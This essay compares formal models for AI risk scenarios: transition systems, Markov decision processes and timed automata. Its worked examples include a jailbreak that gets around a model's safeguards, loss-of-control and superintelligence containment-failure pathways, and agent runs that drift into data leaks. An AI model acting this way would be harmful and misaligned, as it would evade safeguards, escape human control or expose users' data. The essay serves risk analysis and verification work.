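# Choosing a Formal Model for AI Risk Scenarios: Transition Systems, Markov Decision Processes, Continuous-Time Models and Timed Automata

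## What a scenario model contains and which formalisms are available

An AI risk scenario describes how developing or using artificial intelligence could end in serious harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events that runs from a single hazard, the source of the risk, to a concrete harm. According to the paper, a well-formed scenario names the starting event, the conditions it depends on, the steps in between, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the harm at the end. People often write such chains in prose, but a formal model has a fixed set of situations and a fixed set of moves between them, so that a computer can work out what follows.

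A *formalism* is a mathematical language for building models, with rules for what a model contains and how it behaves. Computer scientists use formalisms to check systems such as flight controls and communication protocols, and four families of them can also describe AI risk scenarios. A labelled transition system (LTS) consists only of states and named moves between them. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds probabilities and decisions. A continuous-time Markov decision process (CTMDP) also has random waiting times, while a timed automaton has clocks and hard deadlines. The choice depends mostly on the question and on which numbers the analyst can defend.

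### A story as states and moves

In an example scenario, a company sells access to a powerful AI model with safeguards that stop it from helping with cyberattacks. An outsider finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards. Either someone reports the jailbreak to the company, or a criminal uses it first and brings down a power grid. If the company receives a report, it can fix the safeguards and keep selling access, or withdraw the model permanently.

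This story has five situations: Guarded, Exposed (a jailbreak exists and the company does not know), Reported, Withdrawn and Attack. Five moves connect them:

- Guarded → Exposed: an outsider finds a jailbreak
- Exposed → Reported: someone tells the company
- Exposed → Attack: a criminal uses the jailbreak
- Reported → Guarded: the company patches the hole
- Reported → Withdrawn: the company takes the model off the market

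Each situation is a *state*, a description containing everything the model needs to determine what may happen next. Withdrawn and Attack are *absorbing states*, because no move leads out of them. The list is already a complete LTS. A chain like those Touzet and colleagues describe is one path through it (Guarded, Exposed, Attack). The LTS also contains all the other paths, including an endless one in which the company keeps patching new jailbreaks.

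Analysts can agree on states and moves first and debate the numbers later, because models with and without numbers can share the same structure. *Uniform Labeled Transition Systems for Nondeterministic, Probabilistic, and Stochastic Process Calculi* (Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti, 2011) uses a general model in which a state and the name of a move lead to a function that gives every possible next state a value. If the values are yes and no, the model is an ordinary LTS. If they are probabilities, it is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), in which chance alone picks each next state. If they are rates, meaning chances per unit of time, it is a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), in which the waiting times are random too.

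### What an analyst can ask

Some questions can be answered from the moves alone, such as whether an attack can happen and whether it must. It can, because two moves lead from Guarded to Attack, but it doesn't have to, because the company can withdraw the model first. Answering such questions is the classic use of model checking, in which an algorithm goes through all the behaviours of a model and decides whether a stated property holds. Hartmanns (2015), in *On the Analysis of Stochastic Timed Systems*, gives the two standard forms of property: safety, which requires that bad things never happen, and liveness, which requires that something good always eventually happens. His example of a safety property is that an airliner's thrust reversers never engage in flight, as they did on Lauda Air Flight 004 in 1991.

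Estimating *how likely* an attack is requires a model with probabilities, which can be used to compute a reachability probability, the chance that the model ever gets to a given set of states. Estimating *how soon* an attack will come requires durations. Finding *the best policy* requires a model that separates the company's decisions from chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here whether to patch or withdraw when a report comes in. One may also need to check whether *a deadline is always met*, such as whether the company deals with every report within three days, and a short average response time is not enough to show this.

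*The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports on QComp, a friendly competition between verification programs, and lists the basic numerical questions. These concern reachability probabilities, expected costs or rewards up to a goal, and long-run averages. An analyst can also limit the number of moves, the time or the cost, and ask for the highest probability of reaching a goal within that limit. If a model contains open choices, the analyst asks for the minimum or maximum value over all ways of making them.

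### Nondeterminism and probability

Exposed and Reported each have two moves leading out, and the model so far gives no probabilities for either pair. This is called *nondeterminism*. *Models*, a documentation page for the model checker Storm, explains it as a choice without any information about likelihood, so an analysis has to take every possible resolution into account. Hartmanns lists several reasons for leaving a choice open. The choice may belong to an unknown environment, the modeller may want to drop detail, the designers may still be free to decide, or nobody may know. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), the report on a later QComp, distinguishes between controllable and adversarial choices, which is important for risk work. The company can control its decision to patch or withdraw, but not what the criminal does.

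A probability of one half used to fill such a gap is a claim about the world and needs evidence as much as any other number.

Suppose there is evidence for only one of the two choices. In one case out of ten (an invented figure), a criminal gets to a jailbreak before anyone reports it. The company's decision stays open, so the model is now an MDP, and the probability of an attack depends on the company's policy. If the company withdraws the model at the first report, the probability is 10%. If it patches every time, the model goes back to Guarded, another jailbreak turns up, and the company faces the same 10% risk again. The chance of getting through $n$ rounds without an attack is $0.9^n$, which is 35% after ten rounds and approaches zero, so an attack is certain in the long run. The probability of an attack therefore ranges from 10% to 100%. Hartmanns notes that results for MDPs usually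 take this form, an interval from the minimum to the maximum.

A similar-looking question has a different answer in the LTS, where an attack is not inevitable because the endless path of successful patches exists. With probabilities added, that path still exists but has probability zero.

The range covers the choices of a single decision-maker. If the criminal's choice had also been left open, the minimum would assume that the criminal and the company both work to prevent an attack, and the maximum would assume that both work to cause one. Modelling two parties with opposed goals requires a game, which Hahn and colleagues mention as an extension but do not include in their family of formalisms.

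The 100% also rests on the assumption, shared by all the probabilistic models here, that the future depends only on the present state and not on the path that led there. This is called the *Markov property*. Guarded is the same state after the ninth patch as on the first day, so the model can't represent the company learning from experience. Suppose the company does learn, and each round carries half the risk of the one before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The state then has to include the number of patches so far. Under the policy of always patching, the probability that an attack ever happens falls from 100% to about 19%, even though the risk in the first round is unchanged. A modeller who thinks history matters has to include the relevant history in the state.

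### Steps, random waits and hard bounds

An MDP or DTMC moves in steps, without specifying how long each step lasts. In the example, an attack comes after ten rounds on average if the company always patches, but ten rounds could mean ten weeks or ten years. A modeller can set every step to a month, but then finding a jailbreak and reporting it would each take exactly a month. Storm's documentation describes this notion of time as discrete or "time-abstract", and Hartmanns does not regard DTMCs and MDPs as truly timed models.

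In continuous time each wait has a length of its own. Say that a new jailbreak appears 90 days after the last patch on average, that a report takes one day on average, that a criminal would need nine days on average, and that a patch takes one day. If all these waits are random in the standard way (more on this in a moment), report and criminal run a race, and the criminal wins with probability

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 1} = \frac{1}{10},$$

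the same one in ten as before. But now the model also has an answer to "how soon": on average about 918 days, or two and a half years, until an attack.

"Random in the standard way" means that the waits follow the exponential distribution. An event with rate $\lambda$ has the same chance per unit of time however long one has already waited, and the probability that the wait exceeds $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. This preserves the Markov property because the model need not record how long it has been in a state. Hartmanns also justifies the choice on the grounds that, if one knows only the rate at which something arrives, the exponential distribution adds the fewest further assumptions (it has the greatest entropy). The drawback is that arbitrarily long waits remain possible. A report that takes one day on average takes more than two days with probability $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, and has a small probability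 of taking a year.

Sometimes an analyst knows the limits on how long events take but not the distribution of those times. Suppose a contract obliges testers to report every jailbreak within two days, they always comply, and no criminal can prepare an attack on a power grid in less than three. A timed automaton uses clocks to enforce both limits, so the report always comes first and the Attack state is unreachable. The model still contains a transition from Exposed to Attack, but the time limits alone, without any probabilities, prevent every run from taking it.

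Hartmanns describes this as the difference between hard and soft real-time systems. A hard real-time system has exact upper and lower limits on its delays. For many systems, such limits are unrealistic or stricter than necessary. For example, an order to buy shares over the internet has no guaranteed arrival time, though we may know the average delay well enough. AI scenarios seem to have both kinds of delay. A legal duty to report within a set number of days is a hard limit, at least if everyone obeys it, while the date of a research breakthrough has no such limit.

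### Expressiveness and tractability

The usual reason for not always choosing the formalism with the most features is a trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. *Expressiveness* is the range of behaviours and questions that a formalism can represent. *Tractability* concerns how the time and memory needed for an answer grow with the size of the model.

In the classic statement of the trade-off, *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue that correct reasoning gets much harder as a language gets more expressive. They were writing about knowledge bases, the collections of facts from which a program draws inferences. In full first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem. Without "all" and "some", an algorithm exists, but probably not a fast one.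 Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, had already found the difficulty of one kind of inference to be "perilously sensitive to small changes in the representation language". The details of these results do not carry over to Markov models, but the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of reasoning does.

The main obstacle for models made of states is state space explosion. Hartmanns explains that a new variable with $m$ possible values can multiply the number of states by $m$. If the company in the example has twenty separate safeguards and the model tracks which of them work, each original state splits into as many as $2^{20}$ states, a little over a million. In timed automata, the state also includes the exact reading of every clock, which can take infinitely many values, so algorithms have to group these values into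 finitely many cases.

Levesque and Brachman also argue that expressiveness is often the ability to leave things unsaid. A DTMC requires the modeller to supply a probability at every branch, while an MDP is more expressive because it lets the modeller leave some choices without probabilities. A more expressive formalism therefore does not always need more numbers, though the analysis then has to cover all the cases the modeller left open. In their view, no single language is best, but some positions on the trade-off are more interesting than others.

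### The family tree

Hahn and colleagues draw twelve formalisms as a family tree, in which each one extends those it connects to further down.

| Formalism | Open choices | Chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled transition system (LTS) | yes | none | order of moves only |
| Discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) | no | picks the next state | steps |
| Continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) | no | picks the next state and the wait | exponential waits |
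| Markov decision process (MDP) | yes | picks the next state | steps |
| Continuous-time MDP (CTMDP) | yes | picks the next state and the wait | exponential waits |
| Timed automaton (TA) | yes | none | clocks with limits |
| Probabilistic timed automaton (PTA) | yes | picks the next state | clocks with limits |
| Markov automaton (MA) | yes | picks the next state and some waits | exponential waits and immediate moves |
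| Stochastic timed automaton (STA) | yes | any distribution | clocks with limits and random waits |
| Hybrid automata (three kinds) | yes | none, discrete or continuous | clocks, and quantities that follow differential equations |

The tree branches, so the formalisms can't all be ranked in a single order from the LTS upward. Adding clocks to an LTS gives a timed automaton, while adding exponential waits and a random next state gives a CTMDP. Neither contains the other. A timed automaton can guarantee that a report never takes more than two days, but it has no probabilities, so it can't be used to compute how likely a one-day report is. A CTMDP gives every wait a probability but can't express a strict two-day limit. An analyst who needs both must use a formalism that combines the branches, such as the stochastic timed automaton. Yet *Behavioural Preorders on Stochastic Systems* (2019), a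 thesis on comparing such models, names timed automata and Markov chains, which are on separate branches, as the two most common formalisms for real-time systems.

The tree has no single root either. Markov chains contain no open choices, so they sit beside the LTS instead of extending it, and the MDP has both the LTS and the DTMC as parents. Researchers also differ over some of the branches. Hahn and colleagues have the CTMDP where Hartmanns's earlier version of the tree has the interactive Markov chain, which treats chosen moves and random waits as separate kinds of transition.

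### What risk analysts use now

Few people who study AI risk work with any of these. Their tools come from nuclear and aerospace engineering and from statistics. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from an initial mishap and branches forwards, usually on whether each safety barrier holds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace both to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of these methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Barrett and Baum use fault trees to set out routes to a catastrophe involving artificial superintelligence, without assigning probabilities to them.

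Recent quantitative work on AI misuse tends to use *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows lead to it from the quantities its probability depends on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, supplied the estimates, and repeated random sampling turned these into a distribution of yearly damage. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk, though Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson,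 Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's contribution to cyber risk has become intolerable, and works through AI-written phishing as an example.

Bayesian networks have real strengths. They make dependencies explicit, and when new evidence arrives, say a test result or an incident, the analyst can update every estimate in the network. What they lack is loops. A Bayesian network defines the joint probability of all its quantities as a product,

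$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i),$$

and this is sure to give a consistent distribution only if no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. The jailbreak story does lead back. The state of the safeguards affects whether a jailbreak exists, the jailbreak affects whether the company patches, and the patch affects the state of the safeguards. An ordinary network can cover one round of this and gives 10%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists the point among the limitations of the approach: a standard network cannot directly represent feedback without extensions.

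The usual extension is to copy the network for each period, with safeguards in January, safeguards in February and so on. Ten copies give the correct 65% for ten rounds. If the same probabilities hold in every period, the copies need few extra numbers. But attackers and defenders adapt, which is the reason for modelling feedback, and the workshop paper warns that building such dynamics into a model substantially increases both the number of parameters and the uncertainty. A Markov model can represent the loop without copies, but it has the same problem when the probabilities change from round to round, as in the example of the company that learns.

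The two traditions overlap. The benchmark collection used in QComp includes fault trees translated into a common format for automata, so an analyst who starts with a fault tree can still use it with a model checker. Markov chains also appear on the margins of the AI risk literature, where Touzet and colleagues mention them as a way to handle processes in which each step depends on the last.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which formalism best suits which class of AI risk. Their examples of formalisms are fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs (a compact relative of event trees), Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, which add decisions to a Bayesian network. They do not mention MDPs or timed automata among these examples. They also point out that if several groups model the same scenario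 with different structures, comparing the results becomes a separate problem.

Workshop participants came closer to agreeing that the field should expect to need several models rather than one best model, partly because different questions need different structures. A model that works for deciding whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard would help most. Jackson and colleagues add that two models can give very different estimates of expected damage per year and still rank interventions in the same order, and the ranking may matter more to someone choosing between them.

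## Pathways to catastrophe as a labelled transition system

Some published accounts of AI catastrophe are already written as a list of steps, so turning them into an LTS takes little further work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six commonly discussed risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and two kinds of loss of control. For each risk, Chin describes a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of one example scenario. Chin assigns no probabilities and says that other scenarios are possible for every risk.

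The pathway for gradual loss of control is the easiest to rewrite. AI systems become good at many tasks, their use spreads, people lose the jobs that paid them, and in the end they cannot afford what they need to survive. That gives four states and three moves:

- Capable → Widespread: organisations adopt AI
- Widespread → Displaced: AI replaces workers
- Displaced → Destitute: incomes run out

Every transition in this graph leads one step closer to harm. That suits a diagram of how harm comes about, but a program searching the graph for a good outcome would find none, even from the first state, because the graph doesn't include one. Chin argues that because most people want general capability, most of the risk management has to happen later, by managing how society takes up AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Both remedies can be modelled as transitions into a fifth state, Adapted,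 one from Widespread and the other from Displaced. An analyst can then ask what happens when one of these exits is missing.

Companies tend to publish less detail than this. Meta says it maps the causal pathways to catastrophic outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that Meta identify the individual steps more precisely, for instance with event trees or fault trees.

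An early fault tree of this kind is the ASI-PATH model by Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

- Such an AI can arise by repeatedly improving itself.
- Someone builds the first self-improving system.
- Containment fails.
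- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" where the literature left it unclear whether two safety measures are both necessary or either is enough.

The tree shows combinations of conditions but not the order of events, and it has no loops. Order matters in Barrett and Baum's account. They note that building the first self-improving system earlier could make its growth slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design it safely. An LTS can represent this with separate states for an early and a late start, each with its own transitions.

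### Definition and operators

An LTS is a tuple $(S, A, \to, s_0)$, where $S$ is a set of states, $A$ is a set of names for moves, $s_0$ is the start state, and $\to\ \subseteq S \times A \times S$ is the set of moves. For example, the triple (Capable, adopt, Widespread) is a move named "adopt" from Capable to Widespread. Moves with the same name can lead from one state to several different states. A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which a move joins each state to the next. By convention, each absorbing state has a move back to itself so that paths reaching it can continue.

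To ask questions about paths, the analyst marks states with facts such as "safe" or "lost" and uses a temporal logic, a language for statements whose truth changes over time. Konur (2010), in *A Survey on Temporal Logics*, distinguishes linear logics, which describe one path at a time, from branching logics, which can quantify over all the paths that leave a state. The best-known branching logic is computation tree logic (CTL). Its operators combine a letter for the paths (E for "some path", A for "all paths") with a letter for the moments along them (F for "at some point", G for "at every point"):

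- **EF** $p$ is true in a state if some path from it reaches a state where $p$ holds.
- **AF** $p$ is true if every path from it reaches such a state.
- **AG** $p$ is true if $p$ holds in every state on every path from it.

Each path includes the present state. AG $p$ is equivalent to "not EF not-$p$", so proving that control is never lost means showing that no path leads to a state where it is lost.

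### A race, a warning and a pause

The following simplified model has six states and contains a loop, which matters below. A build-up of AI leads to a race between developers or to a pause. A race leads to a warning, such as an accident short of disaster, or to loss of control. A warning leads to a pause or to loss of control. A pause either ends in a safe transition or breaks down, in which case the race resumes.

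| State | Next states | Can reach Safe? | Can reach Safe if warnings never lead to a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Race, Pause | yes | yes |
| Race | Warning, Loss | yes | no |
| Warning | Pause, Loss | yes | no |
| Pause | Safe, Race | yes | yes |
| Safe | Safe | yes | yes |
| Loss | Loss | no | no |

At the start, EF safe is true because of the path Build-up, Pause, Safe, and EF lost is true because of the path Build-up, Race, Loss. AF safe and AG not-lost are therefore both false.

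People who write about AI risk often speak of a *point of no return*. In an LTS, this can be defined exactly as a state where EF safe is false, meaning that no sequence of moves leads from it to safety. A backward search finds all such states by elimination. It starts with Safe and repeatedly adds every state that has a move into the set collected so far, until there are none left to add. In the six-state model, it adds Pause first, then Build-up and Warning, and finally Race. Only Loss remains outside the set, so the model's only point of no return is the loss of control itself, which is unsurprising.

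The search is more useful when a move is missing. If governments never respond to warnings, Warning leads only to Loss, and the search stops after collecting Safe, Pause and Build-up. Race is then a point of no return, although nothing bad has happened yet. The moment to worry about is the start of the race, and a warning comes too late. Chin's pathway is similar. Its point of no return is Destitute when both exits are in place, but removing the move that secures people's incomes shifts it to Displaced, so the last chance to act comes while AI use is spreading.

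This definition is generous because EF safe needs only one path to safety, even one that depends on luck and every rival's cooperation. If a competitor decides whether a pause holds, a developer in the Pause state can reach Safe but cannot guarantee it. A stricter definition would count a state as lost once the people trying to prevent the catastrophe can no longer force a good outcome. Checking this requires modelling the scenario as a game between opposed players. The backward search therefore finds the point at which no path to safety remains, and effective control may have ended well before then.

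### Going round for ever

Even if we assume that loss of control is impossible and delete it from the model, along with the moves that lead to it, AF safe still fails. The system can repeat the path from Race to Warning to Pause and back to Race forever without reaching Safe.

The algorithm for AF also works backwards from Safe, but it adds a state only if *all* of that state's moves lead into the set. Pause has a move to Race, so the algorithm never adds Pause or any state that depends on it. AG EF safe, however, is true in this reduced model, because safety remains reachable from every state. The two properties are easy to confuse. Konur paraphrases AG EF $p$ as $p$ holding on all paths after some time, but safe never holds on the endless cycle of failed pauses.

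Analysts who find such a path unrealistic can exclude it with a *fairness assumption*. Weak fairness requires that a move which stays available without interruption must eventually happen. This is no help here, since the move from Pause to Safe stops being available whenever a pause breaks down. Strong fairness requires that a move which becomes available again and again, for ever, must eventually happen. Every round passes through Pause, so under strong fairness some pause finally succeeds and AF safe becomes true. (With loss of control back in the model, strong fairness yields only that the story ends one way or the other.)

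Whether the fairness assumption is justified depends on the system. An engineer can guarantee fairness on a processor by building a scheduler that gives every program its turn, but nobody can build one for diplomacy. Probabilities justify the assumption when every round has the same chance of success, but not in the jailbreak story, where the company halves its risk with each patch and will probably never suffer an attack.

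Software developers make the same assumption, usually without noticing. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for endless loops in 6,549 public code repositories for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. They confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. One project calls the model again each time its output requests another web search, and appends each exchange to the message history, so the calls also get longer. The loop has an exit, but only the model's output can trigger it. EF end is therefore true, but AF end is false unless one assumes that the model will eventually stop requesting searches. Hou and colleagues count a loop as bounded only if it has a hard limit, such as a maximum number of turns, which makes AF end true without any assumption about the model.

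A loop with no exit is a simpler mistake. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of a multi-agent workflow that cost $47,000 before anyone noticed, when a properly limited run should have cost less than $50. In the paper's example code, a research agent passes its work to an analysis agent, which passes it to a verification agent, which always passes it back. EF end is false from the first step, because the research agent's only move leads into the loop. The workflow therefore starts past the point of no return defined above, and a backward search would have found the error before the first call.

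### The size of the graph

Both searches are fast because they look at each state and each move a bounded number of times. Konur shows more generally that checking a CTL formula takes time linear in the size of the model and of the formula. For linear temporal logic, and for CTL*, which combines the two logics, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so in practice no fast general algorithm is known. That difficulty comes from long formulas, though, and the questions in this section need only short ones.

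Even an analysis that is linear in the size of the model becomes impractical when the model is enormous. If each of ten developers has its own copy of the six-state model, so that one may be pausing while another races, a joint state has to record where all ten are, and there are $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ possibilities. If one developer moves at a time, the graph has 806,215,680 transitions, excluding self-loops on absorbing states. A computer can still manage that, since marking each state as visited takes one bit, or under eight megabytes in total. With twenty developers there are about 3.7 quadrillion states, and the same marks would take about 457 terabytes.

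*Abstraction* shrinks the model by merging states. If one developer's loss of control is a catastrophe for everyone, all the joint states with at least one developer in Loss can be merged into one, which leaves 9,765,626 states and loses nothing of interest. Merging states that behave differently is riskier because it creates new paths. If Race and Pause were merged, for example, a pause would seem to lead directly to loss of control. If the search finds no path to disaster in the merged model, there is none in the detailed model either, but a path it does find may not exist in the detailed model.

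*Bisimulation* is the test for which states can be merged without this side effect. Two states are bisimilar if they carry the same facts and each can match every move of the other with a move of the same name, where the two moves lead to bisimilar states. A pause by treaty and a pause by voluntary agreement are bisimilar if both can lead to Safe or to Race and the model uses the same names for the moves. Merging bisimilar states leaves every CTL answer unchanged. If ten developers are interchangeable, the model only needs to record *how many* are in each state, which reduces the 60 million joint states to 3,003, or to 1,002 if all the catastrophes become one state. Real developers differ in size, location and the laws they are under, and each difference that affects their moves makes the reduction smaller.

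*Symbolic methods* leave the states unchanged but describe sets of them with formulas instead of listing them. The formula "no developer is in Loss" describes 9,765,625 states, and a program can compute all the predecessors of such a set in one operation. This works well when the sets have simple descriptions. They may not, and the formulas can then become as unmanageable as the lists.

Published models of AI agents are small. *Token Coherence* (2026) models three agents that share one piece of data, using about 2,400 states. It predicts that the results will hold for ten agents but does not check this. *TraceFix* (2026), a system for repairing the rules by which agents coordinate, limits how many messages may wait in each queue and checks every possible order of events within those limits. A run that would exceed a limit counts as a violation, so the limits cannot hide a problem. The same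 precaution would suit a scenario model that allows, say, at most five failed pauses.

Specification may be a bigger obstacle than size. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a language model turns a prose scenario into states and moves, a person should check the moves by hand.

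### Checking AI agent workflows

Few people have run such checks on scenarios of catastrophe, but some have run them on AI agents, whose developers often write down the permitted order of steps as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph from programs written in four common frameworks and runs six checks on it without executing the programs. One is the backward search described above, which tests whether the agent can still reach an exit from every step it can get to. Others detect steps with no way onward, or graphs with no step at which a human approves the work. When a check fails, the tool can print an example path to the fault.

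Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps each. They wrote the workflows themselves, based on patterns and known mistakes in the frameworks' documentation, so the results measure what the tool can detect, not how common the faults are in practice. Five of the 18 had a structural defect. In an email assistant, for example, replies to ordinary messages would never have been sent because the drafting step was not connected to the sending step. Ten had no human approval step, though some of those were so low-risk that they arguably didn't need one. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

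The tool also checks rules about order, such as "a human reviews every drafted email". It turns each rule into a small automaton that tracks whether the rule has been broken, then searches all combinations of workflow step and automaton state. Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 rules and compared this search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found every violation of two common kinds of rule that the random runs found, plus a missing email review that they did not. One rule requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it, and a step limit like this is the closest an untimed model can get to a deadline.

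One of their checks carries over directly to scenarios. To find out whether an agent can use a dangerous tool without human approval, they delete all the human steps and see whether the tool is still reachable. Deleting Warning from the six-state model leaves the path from Build-up through Race to Loss intact, so control can be lost without any warning. Deleting Pause instead makes Safe unreachable, so every route to safety in this model includes a pause. Someone who believes a race can end safely would want to dispute that before looking at any numbers.

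A bare graph misses many of the faults that developers report in real projects. Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 as errors in workflow design. About a quarter were visible in the graph alone. The rest depended on what the steps do. For instance, if two steps run at the same time and write to the same variable, one result can overwrite the other even though the graph looks sound. Chen and colleagues added this kind of information to the graph and tested their tool on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions. The tool found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real projects.

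Modelling most of these hidden faults requires neither probabilities nor clocks. They arise because a workflow step is only part of the state, and what happens next also depends on the data. An LTS can include the data, but it then needs more states. A scenario model has the same weakness if its Pause state doesn't record whether anyone is verifying the pause, and switching to an MDP would not fix it.

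### Remote paths and likely ones

An LTS represents a one-in-a-million path and a near-certain one in the same way. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Race and Warning each lead directly to loss of control one time in ten and that nine pauses in ten succeed. A race then eventually ends in loss of control about 21% of the time. If the two risks are one in a thousand instead, the graph is the same but the figure is 0.2%.

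Treating every path as possible also produces false alarms. The first stage of Hou and colleagues' tool, which works from the code alone, flagged 340 possible endless loops, of which 272 were not real failures. In a second stage, a language model looked for reasons to dismiss each flagged loop, which cut the list to 74 without losing any of the 68 real failures. This stage removed most of the false alarms by examining more closely what the code could do, without using probabilities. Xavier and colleagues' search also follows paths that an agent's own decisions might rule out, and they have not measured how many false alarms result.

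The objection has much less force when the answer is no. If Safe is unreachable from Race, its probability is zero whatever numbers anyone attaches to the moves, so analysts who disagree about every estimate still have to accept the result. An LTS is enough to determine whether an outcome is possible at all, whether every route to it passes through a certain step, whether an alert procedure can end without a decision, or which missing transition makes a bad state impossible to recover from. It is also the sensible choice when nobody can defend any numbers, provided that the analyst does not take "possible" to imply anything about likelihood.

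The formula EF lost, which is true whenever loss of control is reachable, is a poor guide to how much a safety measure helps. Ruling out loss of control in the six-state model requires removing both moves into Loss or both moves into Race. With the invented figures, removing only the direct move from Race to Loss would cut the risk from 21% to 11%. EF lost would still be true, so an analyst with only the graph would record no improvement.

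## AI agent records and intrusion response: adding probabilities and decisions

A model can show the drop from 21% to 11% only if its moves have probabilities, and the probabilities in that example were not based on evidence. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. But a developer can estimate probabilities for an AI agent by running the same agent hundreds of times, logging each step and counting how often one situation follows another.

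The simplest model for such counts is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). It has a finite set of states and a matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the next state is $j$ when the current state is $i$, so each row sums to one. When a DTMC describes an AI agent, these probabilities cover the agent's own decisions as well as other random events.

### From harmless steps to a data leak

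Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, estimated such a chain from the behaviour of Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave it 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment, most of them five to ten times, and collected 357 runs with 2,947 steps. They studied violations that build up from steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent may have good reason to read a customer's file, to write a summary and to send an email, but together these steps can leak the customer's data.

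Their state has three parts:

- Data exposure: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on five levels from none to credentials
- Tool level: the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far (reading, writing files, running code or using the network)
- Reversibility: whether its latest action can be undone fully, partly or not at all

These combine into 60 states, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated. For example, access to credentials alone is Elevated. An agent that has accessed sensitive data, has used the network and takes an irreversible step, such as sending an email, is in Violated. This state is absorbing because the step can't be undone.

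Data exposure and tool level are monotone, meaning they can rise during a run but never fall. This helps to justify the Markov property. Suppose an agent reads a password file at its second step and a public web page at its third. If the state described only the latest step, it would omit the password file, and the danger of a later email would depend on history outside the state. A running maximum keeps the exposure from the password file in the state, but not the number of files read, so an agent that has read one confidential file has the same maximum as one that has read fifty.

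Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chain by counting the moves between risk levels in 285 of the runs and dividing each count by its row total.

| From | to Safe | to Mild | to Elevated | to Critical | to Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

The 13% chance of moving directly from Mild to Violated has a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 16%. That interval is calculated as if the 2,375 observed moves were independent, but they come from repeated runs of only 40 tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

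### How a run ends

The chance of each possible ending follows from the matrix by a single formula. Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of moves among the states that a run eventually leaves, called transient states, and let $R$ hold the probabilities of moves from those states into the absorbing ones. Then

$$B=(I-Q)^{-1}R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each entry of $B$ is the probability that a run from a given transient state ends in a given absorbing state. The inverse equals the sum $I+Q+Q^2+\dots$, and its entries are the expected numbers of steps that a run spends in each transient state before it ends.

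Take an agent with two transient states, "safe" and "exposed", and two endings, "violation" and "finished". From safe, it becomes exposed with probability 0.1, finishes with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays safe. From exposed, it commits a violation with probability 0.2, finishes with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays exposed. With rows in the order safe, exposed and the columns of $R$ and $B$ in the order violation, finished,

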